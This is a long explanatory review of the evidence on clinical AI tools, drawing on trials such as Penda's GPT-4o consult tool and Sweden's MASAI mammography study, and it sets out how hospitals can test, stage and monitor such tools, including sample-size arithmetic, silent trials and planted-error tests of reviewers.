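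Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), an NPR story from July, describes this result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The raw counts were slightly higher with AI, though readers could easily take the 23% figure to mean that they fell. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool's effect is between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference because treatment failure is rare in primary care.

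The clinicians' recorded decisions improved. Reviewers read the notes from 2,000 visits, and the odds that they judged the diagnosis or treatment plan appropriate were about 1.7 times as high with AI. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, while the model cost 4 cents per patient to run. But the trial found no clear change in how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics for fever, or in how they treated high blood pressure or malnutrition.

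Better decisions may have had little effect on the 14-day failure rate because most patients recover anyway, or because two weeks is too short to show a difference. One clinical officer told NPR about a 4-month-old who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Finding a defect like that could change a child's life but hardly affect the failure rate. It's also possible that the notes improved more than the care did.

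Experts reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts and judged 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. They considered the clinician's decision unjustified in 72% of cases. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, so most of the unjustified decisions must have involved advice that they followed partly or not at all. This looks mainly like under-reliance. The experts judged only 42 alerts unsafe or inappropriate, too few to estimate precisely how often clinicians catch bad advice.

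Both Penda studies measured the gain from clinicians using GPT-4o over clinicians working alone. Neither scored GPT-4o's own plans against the clinicians' decisions, so they don't estimate how much better the two together do than the model alone.

### Mammography screening in Sweden

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial compared this with a workflow using Transpara 1.7.0, a commercial AI system, among 105,934 women screened in 2021 and 2022. The software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, about 7% of the total. For scans scored 8 or higher, the software also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists were supposed to display only at the end of their reading.

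*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the final results on interval cancers, which appear between a normal screening result and the next round. The interval cancer counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

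| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

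With AI, radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and false alarms hardly changed. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did. Lund University's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", is true of the counts, but the trial did not establish that the AI workflow caused the reduction.

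The women were assigned to groups at random, so both groups should have had about the same number of cancers. Screening with AI found 76 more, but only 11 fewer appeared before the next round. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at the next screening. Others might never have harmed the woman, which doctors call overdiagnosis, and counting those as successes raises the measured sensitivity. The evidence on overdiagnosis is mixed. The lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts did not increase, with three in each group, but among invasive cancers the lowest grade increased the most, from 67 to 100. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

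### Why a test of the model alone could not replace the MASAI trial

In MASAI, the model's score determined how many radiologists read each scan, and the model also gave them information. If a scan showing cancer wrongly got a low score, only one radiologist read it instead of two. The harm from that error depended on whether that radiologist still saw the cancer, which no test of the model alone could measure.

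The radiologists could also see the risk scores while reading. Hernström and colleagues hoped that this would help them recall fewer healthy women with low scores and miss fewer cancers in women with high scores. The idea fits Evans and colleagues' finding that radiologists miss fewer cancers when cancer is common. But seeing the scores may also make radiologists least alert when the model has missed a cancer.

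For the riskiest 1.2% of scans, radiologists were told to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of these 655 women. The other 400 or so would also have been called back for more tests if the hospital had automatically recalled everyone above the risk threshold.

The trial can't separate the effect of the scores from that of the marks or the number of readers. A screening programme that used the same software to replace one radiologist on every scan would test a different workflow. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes two other designs. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, replacing one of two radiologists with AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists did. In a Korean study, adding AI to a single radiologist's reading increased detection by 13.8%. The review gives a pooled result for these two studies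 and MASAI but advises against using it, because the three studies were designed to answer different questions.

### Certified software that saved time

A regulator's approval doesn't guarantee that a tool makes doctors more accurate. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports a randomised trial of Prof. Valmed, a language model already on the market. It has carried the EU's CE mark, which allows its sale there for medical use, since March 2025. The trial did not take place in working clinics. Knitza and colleagues asked 82 doctors from seven institutions in Germany and Norway, only about a quarter of them rheumatologists, to diagnose three written cases of rheumatic disease.

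Doctors with the software took an average of 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 seconds for a control group using their normal resources. The assisted doctors' most likely diagnosis was correct in 33.3% of cases, compared with 35.0% in the control group. The software alone also scored 33.3%. Before using it, the assisted doctors had been right only 22% of the time, so the software seems to have brought them to about the control group's level, but faster.

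The time saved could be useful in a busy department, but the assisted doctors became more overconfident. Their average confidence rose from 39% to 57%, while their accuracy rose only from 22% to 33%. The researchers also saw signs of substantial over-reliance on the AI. The study used only three cases, so a different choice of diseases could have changed the accuracy results considerably. A trial with real patients would be needed to show whether the time saved justifies the extra confidence in wrong answers.

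### Computer-aided detection in US mammography

Records from routine care can overturn a favourable early impression. In 1998 the FDA approved the first computer-aided detection (CAD) system for mammography, which marked suspicious spots for a radiologist to look at again. In *Screening Mammography with Computer-aided Detection* (2001), an early study of 12,860 women, Freer and Ulissey read each mammogram and recorded an opinion before looking at the marks. The marks raised the number of cancers found from 41 to 49. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, began paying extra for CAD, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on about three-quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

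*Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) analyzed records of 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities, seven of which had adopted the technology. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% after adoption, and biopsies rose by about 20%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but the increase could have been due to chance, and the number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms barely changed. Overall accuracy, measured by the AUC, fell from 0.92 to 0.87.

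Lehman and colleagues (2015) studied computer-aided detection (CAD) in newer digital mammography in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*. Among more than 600,000 mammograms, sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and specificity was almost the same. 107 of the radiologists read some mammograms with CAD and some without. Their sensitivity was lower with it (83.3% compared with 89.6%), possibly because they looked less carefully at areas the software had not marked.

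The early design may explain some of the conflict. As in the trials that recorded doctors' first answers, radiologists who know that help is coming may try less hard at first, which would exaggerate the gain. The registry studies avoided this problem, but the facilities and patients with CAD may have differed from those without it in ways the researchers could not adjust for. Comparing radiologists with themselves removes differences in skill, but not differences between patients. Together, the studies make a large benefit from CAD unlikely, and it took 17 years after approval to assemble them.

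Modern software may well do better. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screens after AI came into use, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers 463,094 women in Germany. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, with about the same recall rate. The Danish figures compare different periods, and the German radiologists chose when to use the AI, so both comparisons are weaker evidence than a randomised one. MASAI's similar gain in detection makes them more believable.

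### Detection without AI after a period of using it

A tool could improve clinicians' decisions while they use it and still weaken their skills. The best-known evidence for this is a study at four Polish centres, Budzyń and colleagues' *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The 19 doctors in the study had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, they found an adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those done without AI afterwards.

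The 95% interval for this 6-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The main criticism is that other things may have changed between the two three-month periods the study compared. The centres recorded 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been more rushed or more tired. Three months also seems a short time for such experienced doctors to lose so much skill.

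Another result makes loss of skill less likely to be the whole explanation. In the second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the colonoscopies they did with AI, which is lower than their rate without AI in the first period. In a randomised trial by Repici and colleagues, by contrast, AI raised detection from 40.4% to 54.8%. The Polish patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, or the heavier workload may have affected all procedures. Some loss of skill is still possible. A better test would randomly assign doctors to several months with or without AI and then compare both groups' detection rates without it.

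Penda's experience suggests that using an AI tool can also improve clinicians' own work. Among clinicians with AI Consult, the share of visits in which the model's first response was red on at least one topic fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45–50% among the others. Korom and colleagues think the clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes. They may also have learned to write notes that the model accepts, which can't be ruled out because nobody tested them without the tool. AI Consult also gives users more practice than colonoscopy software does, because it comments after the clinician has written something, while colonoscopy software marks growths as they come into view.

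### What monitoring signals can hide

A hospital that has adopted a tool can collect some signals automatically, but most of them have both a reassuring and a worrying explanation.

| Signal | Reassuring explanation | Worrying explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Few overrides | The model is nearly always right | Reviewers accept its output without checking |
| Many overrides | Reviewers are catching errors | Reviewers are rejecting good advice |
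| Less time per case | The tool saves routine work | Reviewers have stopped looking carefully |
| A steady share of flagged cases | The model and patients haven't changed | The model misses more disease, but the total barely moves |
| No errors in an audit of agreed cases | Shared errors are rare | The sample is too small, or the auditor makes the same mistakes |

Two hospitals can report the same override rate even though their final decisions differ in accuracy. Suppose radiologists at each hospital override the X-ray model on 20 of 1,000 images, a rate of 2%. At one, the model is wrong on 20 images, and the radiologists correct exactly those, so all 1,000 decisions are right. At the other, the model is wrong on 100 images, and the radiologists correct 2 of them but also overrule 18 right outputs, so 884 decisions are right.

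Real override rates are just as hard to interpret. MASAI's radiologists did not recall about 61% of the women with the highest risk scores, and the trial still found more cancers with few extra false alarms. Penda's clinicians ignored 23% of the red alerts that the experts reviewed, and the experts thought most of the clinicians' responses were unjustified. Checking the decisions against later diagnoses or expert review explained the rates in both cases.

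Penda's "left in red" rate has the same problem. A high rate could mean that clinicians weren't seeing the alerts, weren't reading them, or had read them and disagreed. The alerts were also an imperfect guide to quality. The panel found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the last treatment response was red, but also in 34% of those where it was green. For diagnostic tests, the colour was not clearly related to errors. Once managers rank clinicians by such a rate, some may change their notes just to clear the alert.

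Time per case needs to be measured alongside accuracy, with an independent measure for each. In Knitza and colleagues' trial, the assisted doctors took less than half as long as the others and were about as accurate, but their times alone would not have revealed even a large drop in accuracy. An average can also hide a few cases that a reviewer approved in seconds, so the shortest times are worth examining separately.

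Drift is a change in the patients, the equipment or the model's performance after adoption. Hospitals often watch for it by counting the model's outputs, which can miss a serious decline. In the earlier screening example, for every 1,000 people screened, the model flagged 18 of the 20 with cancer and 98 healthy people. If its sensitivity fell from 90% to 70%, it would flag 14 cancers, and the total flagged would drop only from 116 to 112. A change in the mix of patients could easily produce the same drop. To detect the fall in sensitivity, hospitals need later diagnoses, which for screening may take two years to arrive.

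An outside study in 2021 found that a widely used model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had an AUC of only 0.63. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that routine use had not revealed this weak performance.

An override rate doesn't capture errors that the clinician and the model share. To look for these, a hospital can audit cases where the two agreed by having a second clinician read a random sample without seeing the earlier decision. In screening, the sample may need to be very large. In the earlier example, 2 of 884 unflagged people had cancer. If the radiologist also cleared all 884, a random audit of 300 would include neither cancer about 44% of the time. A hospital can find more shared errors by sampling more heavily from high-risk patients, or by checking cancer registries for people it had cleared.

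### Who should monitor, and how much

Manufacturers, hospitals and regulators each have only part of the information. A manufacturer can compare many sites but often doesn't learn what happened to the patients. A hospital can find that out but may have too few cases. In the US, the FDA can order a manufacturer to study a device already on the market, but it has said its authority is limited and it lacks the resources to do much more of this.

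*Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, from the US policy institute Paragon Health Institute, argues for narrow, inexpensive monitoring. It would concentrate on devices that could cause meaningful harm and may give different outputs for the same input. Devices that adapt to new data would undergo their original tests again at increasingly long intervals. For devices whose output varies by design, such as language models, hospitals would record errors and safety events and voluntarily submit summary figures to a shared registry. Existing safety processes would cover everything else. Paragon is concerned that heavy monitoring would slow adoption and favour wealthy hospitals over smaller ones.

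Others want more devices to be monitored, or want hospitals to do more of the monitoring themselves. EU law already requires post-market surveillance for medical devices in every class. In the US, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published voluntary guidance in 2025 that includes continuing quality monitoring by hospitals. Nicholas Okumu, a surgeon and AI researcher in Nairobi, told NPR that "even AI that's approved can still cause harm, so oversight has to stay active".

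Paragon is right that pooling data is valuable. If a hospital sees 100 cancers a year and measures a sensitivity of 90%, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 84% to 96%. The hospital could not reliably detect a fall to 85% within a year, but 20 hospitals pooling their data could.

However, its test for which devices need attention seems too narrow. CAD software could mark the same image the same way every time and still fail to help radiologists. Repeating the manufacturer's original tests would have shown only that the product was stable. Ordinary safety reports probably would not have revealed the problem either, because a cancer missed with CAD looks much like one missed without it. A tool's dependence on its reviewers therefore seems at least as good a reason for monitoring as variable output. Monitoring these tools too would mean more work for hospitals, but much of it could be done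 through small audits.

### How the evidence from clinics compares with the laboratory studies

Randomised trials are the best way to find out whether a workflow caused a difference, but their results apply to a particular model and time. MASAI's final results came out more than four years after the first women joined, and newer competitors to GPT-4o were available before the Penda trial was published. Rare harms are also difficult to study this way, as Mateen's estimate of 139,000 people suggests. Registries can cover far more people and follow them through software updates, but they leave more doubt about what caused a change.

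Clinicians under-relied on AI in the trials, as they had in the laboratory. In the studies on written cases, doctors often left good suggestions out of their answers, and Penda's clinicians did not fully follow most red alerts even though the advice was usually sound. Penda's gains after coaching also suggest that a short laboratory session can underestimate what clinicians will achieve once they know a tool. In MASAI, the gain in detection was about 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues raise the possibility that the radiologists learned to work with the software, although the two estimates overlap so much that the difference could be chance.

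Experiments in which radiologists saw wrong AI outputs gave reason to expect more false alarms and missed cancers in MASAI, but false alarms hardly rose and interval cancers did not clearly change. These findings are compatible because the experiments measured what happens when the output is wrong, while the trial measured the average over all women. The AI could have misled radiologists in a few cases and improved enough decisions in others to outweigh the harm. The experiments also used far more wrong outputs than most clinics would encounter, and MASAI's radiologists were supposed to examine each scan before displaying the AI's marks.

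CAD, by contrast, is a warning, because its promising early results did not carry over to routine use. The registry studies are consistent with the laboratory finding that people search less when software suggests there is nothing to find, but they could not measure radiologists' attention directly. A hospital could test this explanation by having its own radiologists read past cases in which the software left a cancer unmarked, and comparing their readings with and without the software's marks.

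## Fitting the amount of testing to the risk

No hospital can run every kind of study on every AI tool it considers. The MASAI trial took more than four years to produce its final results, while a check of a few hundred stored cases might take a week. Hospitals need a way to decide which tools need a trial and which need only a short check.

### The argument for proportionate testing

The case for matching the amount of testing to the risk has four steps:

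1. Testing takes money and staff time, and patients go without any benefit from the tool until it is over.
2. That cost is worth paying only if the result could change what the hospital does and so prevent harm.
3. A test can prevent more harm when the tool's errors would do more damage, and when people know less about how often it makes them.
4. So testing effort should rise with the likely harm and with the uncertainty.

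Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new tool is harmful and would seriously injure 20 patients in its first year. Otherwise it would prevent 4 such injuries a year. A three-month test before the tool is used would identify a harmful tool 80% of the time. On average, the test would prevent 0.10 × 0.80 × 20 = 1.6 injuries, while the delay would allow 0.90 × 1 = 0.9 injuries that the tool would have prevented. If good studies from similar hospitals had already lowered the estimated chance of harm to 2%, the same test would prevent only 0.32 injuries and the delay would allow 0.98. The hospital would then do better to start using the tool and watch it closely.

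The conclusion also depends on how much the test can reveal. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) applies the EU's legal principle of proportionality to this problem. The paper is about general-purpose models and severe risks such as cyberattacks, but much of its reasoning carries over to clinical tools. Under EU law, a requirement has to be suitable, necessary and balanced. An evaluation is suitable if it gives enough information about the risk, so it should be realistic, rigorous, specific to that risk and sensitive to real changes in performance. It is necessary if nothing less burdensome would be as informative. It is balanced if the burden doesn't clearly outweigh what people learn.

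By these standards, medical exam questions are an unsuitable test for a tool that drafts visit notes, even if they are cheap to run, because they don't measure whether the notes are right. A randomised trial is unnecessary if a reader study would answer the same question.

Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with evaluations that take few resources and moving to more demanding ones if the results are unclear or worrying. In their example, a model that can't exploit a software flaw even when shown the vulnerable code is unlikely to manage it in the real world, so failing the easy test is reassuring. For a clinical tool, failing an easy test is a cause for concern, because a tool that fails on tidy stored cases will probably fail on real patients. The hospital can then reject it without running harder tests. If the tool passes, the hospital has learned only that a harder test is worth running.

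Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a settled method for weighing information against burden, so the final choice is partly a value judgement. They would also consider the size of the company being evaluated. That is harder to accept for hospitals, because a bad tool poses the same risk to a patient at a small hospital as at a large one. Being small is a good reason for a hospital to share the work of testing, but not to accept weaker evidence.

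### Problems with relying on risk tiers

Regulators and hospitals usually assign a tool's risk tier before anyone knows how people will use it. *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* (Tobey, Carr and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of general chatbots, which the EU's AI Act treated as limited risk before it became clear that many people were using them as therapists. A tier that is too low can be hard to correct, because it also reduces the testing that might reveal the mistake.

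One remedy is to treat the risk tier as provisional. The Coalition for Health AI's *Assurance Reporting Checklist (ARC) for Trustworthy Health AI* (2024), a draft for developers and hospitals, has teams update their risk assessment before a pilot, before wider use and regularly afterwards. Each update needs new evidence, so even the lowest-risk tools need a small local check and some monitoring.

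General-purpose tools are hard to place in a tier because each tier belongs to an intended use, and a chatbot can have hundreds. Such tools "seriously challenge the traditional intended use framework", according to a 2025 report from a summit held by the medical journal *JAMA*, quoted by Tobey and colleagues. A hospital can partly avoid this problem by approving tasks instead of tools. It might allow a language model to summarise records and draft letters, test each task separately, and block questions about drug doses until it has tested those too. People will still find other uses, so the hospital needs to check what they ask. The IMDRF suggests logging prompts and replies, with privacy safeguards, and sending risky ones for manual review.

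Tiers can also understate the harm from small errors that happen often. Suppose a note-drafting tool causes minor harm, such as a wasted appointment or a few days on the wrong dose, in 0.2% of visits. Over 5 million visits, that is 10,000 cases of minor harm. A tool in a higher-risk tier that seriously harms 1% of its 2,000 patients would harm 20. Which is worse depends on how one weighs minor harm against serious harm, but the note-drafting tool clearly deserves more testing than its tier suggests.

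This is a problem with the tiers more than with the argument, since "likely harm" ought to include the number of people affected. The Coalition for Health AI adds a population rating to the IMDRF's four categories, although that rating mainly covers effects on whole groups of patients and over longer periods. Wide use also means less testing work per patient. Checking 3,000 notes is a lot of work for one clinic but very little for a developer whose software drafts 5 million.

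### How many cases are enough

If a tool makes severe errors at a rate r, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − r)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on r of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With no severe errors in 300 cases, a hospital can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%, it needs 3,000 cases with no severe errors.

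A good tool can fail such a strict test. A tool with a true severe error rate of 0.02%, one fifth of the 0.1% limit, still has a 45% chance of making at least one severe error in 3,000 cases. The hospital can plan to extend the sample if errors turn up.

| Severe errors found | 95% upper limit | Cases needed to support a rate below 1% | Cases needed to support a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
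| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 480 | 4,800 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 780 | 7,800 |

With one extension, from 3,000 cases to 4,800, the tool with a true rate of 0.02% would pass 78% of the time instead of 55%. The extension also slightly raises the chance of passing a bad tool, from 5% to about 7% for one whose true rate is exactly 0.1%. The hospital should therefore decide beforehand how many extensions to allow.

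The calculation assumes that the cases resemble those the tool will be used on and that checkers find every severe error. It also assumes that the cases are independent. If 3,000 notes come from five doctors who all speak clearly, they reveal little about how the tool handles a doctor who mumbles.

### How many errors the reviewer has to see

A sample large enough to test the model can be far too small to test the reviewer. If the model is wrong in 2% of 3,000 cases, reviewers have only about 60 errors to catch. If they catch 54, the measured catch rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 80% to 95%. The errors they miss could therefore make up about 0.1% to 0.4% of all cases.

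The uncertainty is greater for the most dangerous errors, where the hospital depends most on reviewers. If 6 of the 60 are missed cancers and reviewers catch 5, the interval for that catch rate runs from about 44% to 97%, so the hospital couldn't tell whether reviewers catch nearly all missed cancers or fewer than half.

Planted errors can narrow these ranges. If reviewers see 300 wrong outputs and catch 270, the catch rate is again 90%, but the interval shrinks to between 86% and 93%. If the model is wrong in 2% of cases, about 0.14% to 0.28% of all cases would contain an uncorrected error. Getting 300 errors without planting any would take 15,000 cases.

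The hospital still needs the 3,000 ordinary cases to estimate how often the model is wrong, because planted errors don't measure that. Those cases put the model's error rate between about 1.6% and 2.6%. Allowing for that range as well, the share of cases with an uncorrected error is between about 0.13% and 0.31%. The uncertainty is somewhat larger than this range suggests, because reviewers differ and may be less alert at work than in the test.

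### The stages of evidence, from cheapest to most expensive

Hospitals and developers can gather evidence in stages and stop as soon as a tool fails. The stages below are listed roughly in order of cost, although a large simulation can cost more than a small pilot.

| Stage | Main question | Does the reviewer take part? |
|---|---|---|
| Past data | Is the model right on stored cases? | No |
| Silent trial | Is it still right on current patients, with the hospital's own equipment? | No, because the output is hidden |
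| Simulation with users | What do clinicians do with right and wrong outputs? | Yes, for the first time |
| Supervised pilot | Does the arrangement work safely in real care? | Yes, for the first time with real patients |
| Randomised trial | Are decisions or outcomes better than without the tool? | Yes |
| Monitoring | Does performance hold up over time? | Yes, if the hospital checks final decisions |

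Silent trials can expose failures that tests on stored data miss. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model from the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery for a blockage. On held-out images from the original dataset, its AUC was 0.90. When the researchers ran it silently on 523 kidneys between August and December 2020, its AUC was 0.50, no better than chance. The model flagged every kidney, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity was zero.

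The team first suspected that the patients had changed, because the new ones were younger and more of the blocked kidneys were on the right. Adding age and side to the model barely helped. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the researchers converted the new images to JPEG before giving them to the model, the AUC rose to 0.85. They then retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, where the AUC was 0.91. The second trial was important because they had used the first to find and fix the fault, so the first was no longer an independent test.

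Kwong and colleagues ran a silent trial, in which clinicians didn't see the model's predictions. Hiding the predictions protected the infants from a useless model, but it also meant the trial couldn't show whether a surgeon would have noticed that the model was flagging everyone. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that a silent trial also can't directly establish that a tool reduces workload.

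Silent trials can be fairly small. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports one at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London that covered 1,052 admissions over six months. But there is no agreed way to run them. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 studies published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported technical measures such as the AUC, and far fewer checked the outputs against what clinicians on site had established about the patient. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes an international project, CANAIRI, that is developing guidance. Its leader, Melissa McCradden, would like silent trials to be mandatory.

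Simulation fits well after a silent trial, because the trial supplies real errors the model made on local patients. Showing each of 60 such errors to five clinicians would give 300 readings, although these would be less informative than readings of 300 different errors. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* also recommends studying automation bias and overrides only after the silent stage.

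The hospital needs to set limits for a supervised pilot in advance. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) proposes that every move to a new stage require preset acceptance criteria, named clinical and technical owners, and a way to return to the previous arrangement. The IMDRF sees advantages in starting at a few sites, where a manufacturer can find safety problems and differences in performance before wider release.

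Randomised trials are expensive, and some tools don't need one. *Clinical evaluation of AI for health* (2023), from a group that the International Telecommunication Union ran with the World Health Organization, calls them the ideal design. It accepts that a well-designed observational study may be enough for low-risk tools if it has a relevant comparison, a meaningful outcome and systematic safety reporting. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) analysed 8,532 registered trials and found almost no prospective evaluation of generative or semi-autonomous systems, so hospitals will find few trials of these newer tools to rely on.

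### Three illustrative plans

The plans below apply this reasoning to three imaginary tools. The first drafts a note of each visit for the doctor to correct and sign. The second recommends treatment to a primary care doctor, who decides. The third reports some chest X-rays as normal without a human reading them. The numbers are illustrations, not standards, and a real plan would need a statistician and local data.

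| | Drafts visit notes | Advises on treatment | Clears normal X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDRF category | I or II, if it is a medical device at all | II or III | IV |
| Stages | Past data, simulation, pilot, monitoring | All six | All six |
| Test of the model | 300 recorded visits | 3,000 visits in a silent trial | 1,000 stored scans with serious disease, then 20,000 scans in a silent trial |
| Test of the reviewer | 100 planted errors, half of them omissions | 300 planted errors among 1,200 cases, with 30 clinicians | None for cleared scans; a reader study for the rest |
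| Use with patients | Audit of 300 signed notes, rising to 3,000 in the first year | Small pilot, then a trial with 1,800 expert-reviewed visits per group | 3,000 cleared scans that a radiologist still reads within a day, then a trial with 31,000 scans per group |
| Stopping rule | Pause if 3 of the first 300 signed notes contain a severe error | No pilot unless clinicians catch at least 255 of the 300 errors; pause if severe treatment errors are clearly more common with the tool | Suspend after any missed life-threatening finding; end the pilot after two missed serious findings in the first 1,000 cleared scans |
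| New model version | Repeat the 300 recorded visits | Repeat stored cases, and the reviewer test if the errors or display have changed | Repeat the silent trial before clearing resumes |
| New user group | Repeat the planted-error test, for instance with nurses | Repeat the planted-error test, for instance with trainees | Repeat the reader study with the new radiologists |
| New role | If it starts to suggest treatment, use the plan for treatment advice | If it acts without approval, test it as category III or IV | If it clears more kinds of scan, start again from past data |

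The note-drafting tool gets the lightest plan because a doctor who has just seen the patient can correct the draft, and most errors won't affect treatment. Checkers compare each draft with the recording because the note alone doesn't show what was left out. The stopping rule will pause the pilot about 2% of the time if the true rate of severe errors in signed notes is 0.2%, and about 58% of the time if it is 1%. A hospital that would find a 1% rate unacceptable should therefore not rely on that rule alone, which is one reason to extend the audit to 3,000 notes. The larger audit also addresses the concern about small errors that happen very often.

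The treatment tool is in the moderate tier only because a doctor makes the decision, so testing that doctor gets the most effort in its plan. If doctors caught 255 of 300 planted errors, the lower confidence limit for the catch rate would be just above 80%, before allowing for differences between clinicians. Many tools might fail this test, since even very experienced radiologists caught fewer than half of the wrong suggestions in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment. If a tool fails, the hospital could improve the display or restrict the tool to simpler decisions, but it shouldn't count the doctor as a strong safeguard.

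The 1,800 visits per group would give the trial an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment errors from 20% of visits to 15%. If all visits were independent, 900 per group would be enough, but visits to the same clinician tend to resemble one another. Assuming 50 reviewed visits per clinician and a correlation of 0.02 between them, this similarity doubles the number needed. The trial would still be much too small to detect a change in deaths or other rare harms.

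The X-ray tool needs the most evidence about the model, because nobody will catch its mistakes on the scans it clears. If it would clear 30% of the 20,000 scans in the silent trial, the hospital would have 6,000 cleared scans to check. One missed serious finding among them would support a rate below 0.1% of cleared scans, but two would not. The X-ray model in the earlier screening example, with a sensitivity of 90%, would fail badly, missing about 14 cancers in 6,000 unflagged scans. The hospital should have radiologists reread the cleared scans and should also look up later diagnoses to find errors that people and the model share.

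Radiologists miss disease too, so the trial compares reading with the tool to normal reading. If normal reading misses serious disease on 2 scans per 1,000, about 31,000 scans per group would give an 80% chance of ruling out an increase of 1 per 1,000, provided the tool is no worse. The reader study covers the scans that the tool leaves to radiologists. Disease would be more common among these scans, which could change how radiologists read them.

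A hospital clearing 30,000 scans a year could then have radiologists read a random 5% of them, or 1,500 scans. If they found no missed disease in a year, that would support a rate below 0.2% of cleared scans. Showing again that the rate meets the 0.1% standard would take two years without a miss. Detecting a decline faster would require a larger sample.

### When a change calls for new tests

Language models can change without the hospital doing anything. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) notes that providers release new versions, organisations adjust prompts, and the documents a tool uses change. Contracts should therefore require notice of updates, and the hospital should record which version produced each output.

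Repeating every stage after each update would be wasteful. ITU suggests rerunning a fixed set of unseen cases to show that an updated model performs about as well as the old one, which could avoid a full clinical evaluation each time. This is sensible for the model alone, but the new version can make different errors at the same average rate. If each version is wrong on 60 of the same 3,000 cases but they share only 20 of those errors, the new version makes 40 errors on which nobody has tested the reviewers. The old catch rate probably still applies if these are the same kind of mistake as before, but the hospital should repeat the reviewer test if, for example, the model used to invent symptoms and now leaves out allergies.

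A tool may need new tests when its users or its role change, even if the software stays the same. The rate at which senior doctors catch errors is poor evidence of how often trainees will catch them. Moving a tool from second reader to first reader also changes what the clinician sees before forming an opinion, so the earlier measurement no longer describes how the tool is used.

### What health bodies advise hospitals

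The American Medical Association's *AI Tool Evaluation Guide* (2025), updated in February 2026, is for doctors without deep technical knowledge. It has them ask who is responsible for reviewing the output, whether anyone has validated the tool prospectively, how performance differs between settings, and how the vendor will handle updates. It treats a lack of real-world validation as a reason to look further, not as an automatic disqualification. The guide lets each practice decide how much risk is acceptable. A doctor could follow up the question about review by planting errors in the output and checking whether the reviewer catches them.

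The Coalition for Health AI's checklist is closer to the staged plans, with checkpoints before the pilot, before full use and during monitoring. A "reporter" collects the evidence and a separate reviewer judges whether it meets each criterion. Ideally, an independent outside body also reviews the evidence.

Norway's health directorate, Helsedirektoratet, tells hospitals in *Testing of the AI system* (2025) to test both the system and its environment, including the workflow and the connections to other software. It also says the agreement with the vendor should set out each side's responsibilities, which errors the hospital will accept, and how the parties will resolve problems. The agreement is a good place to write down a stopping rule, because a hospital will find it easier to switch off a tool it has paid for if it agreed on a limit in advance.

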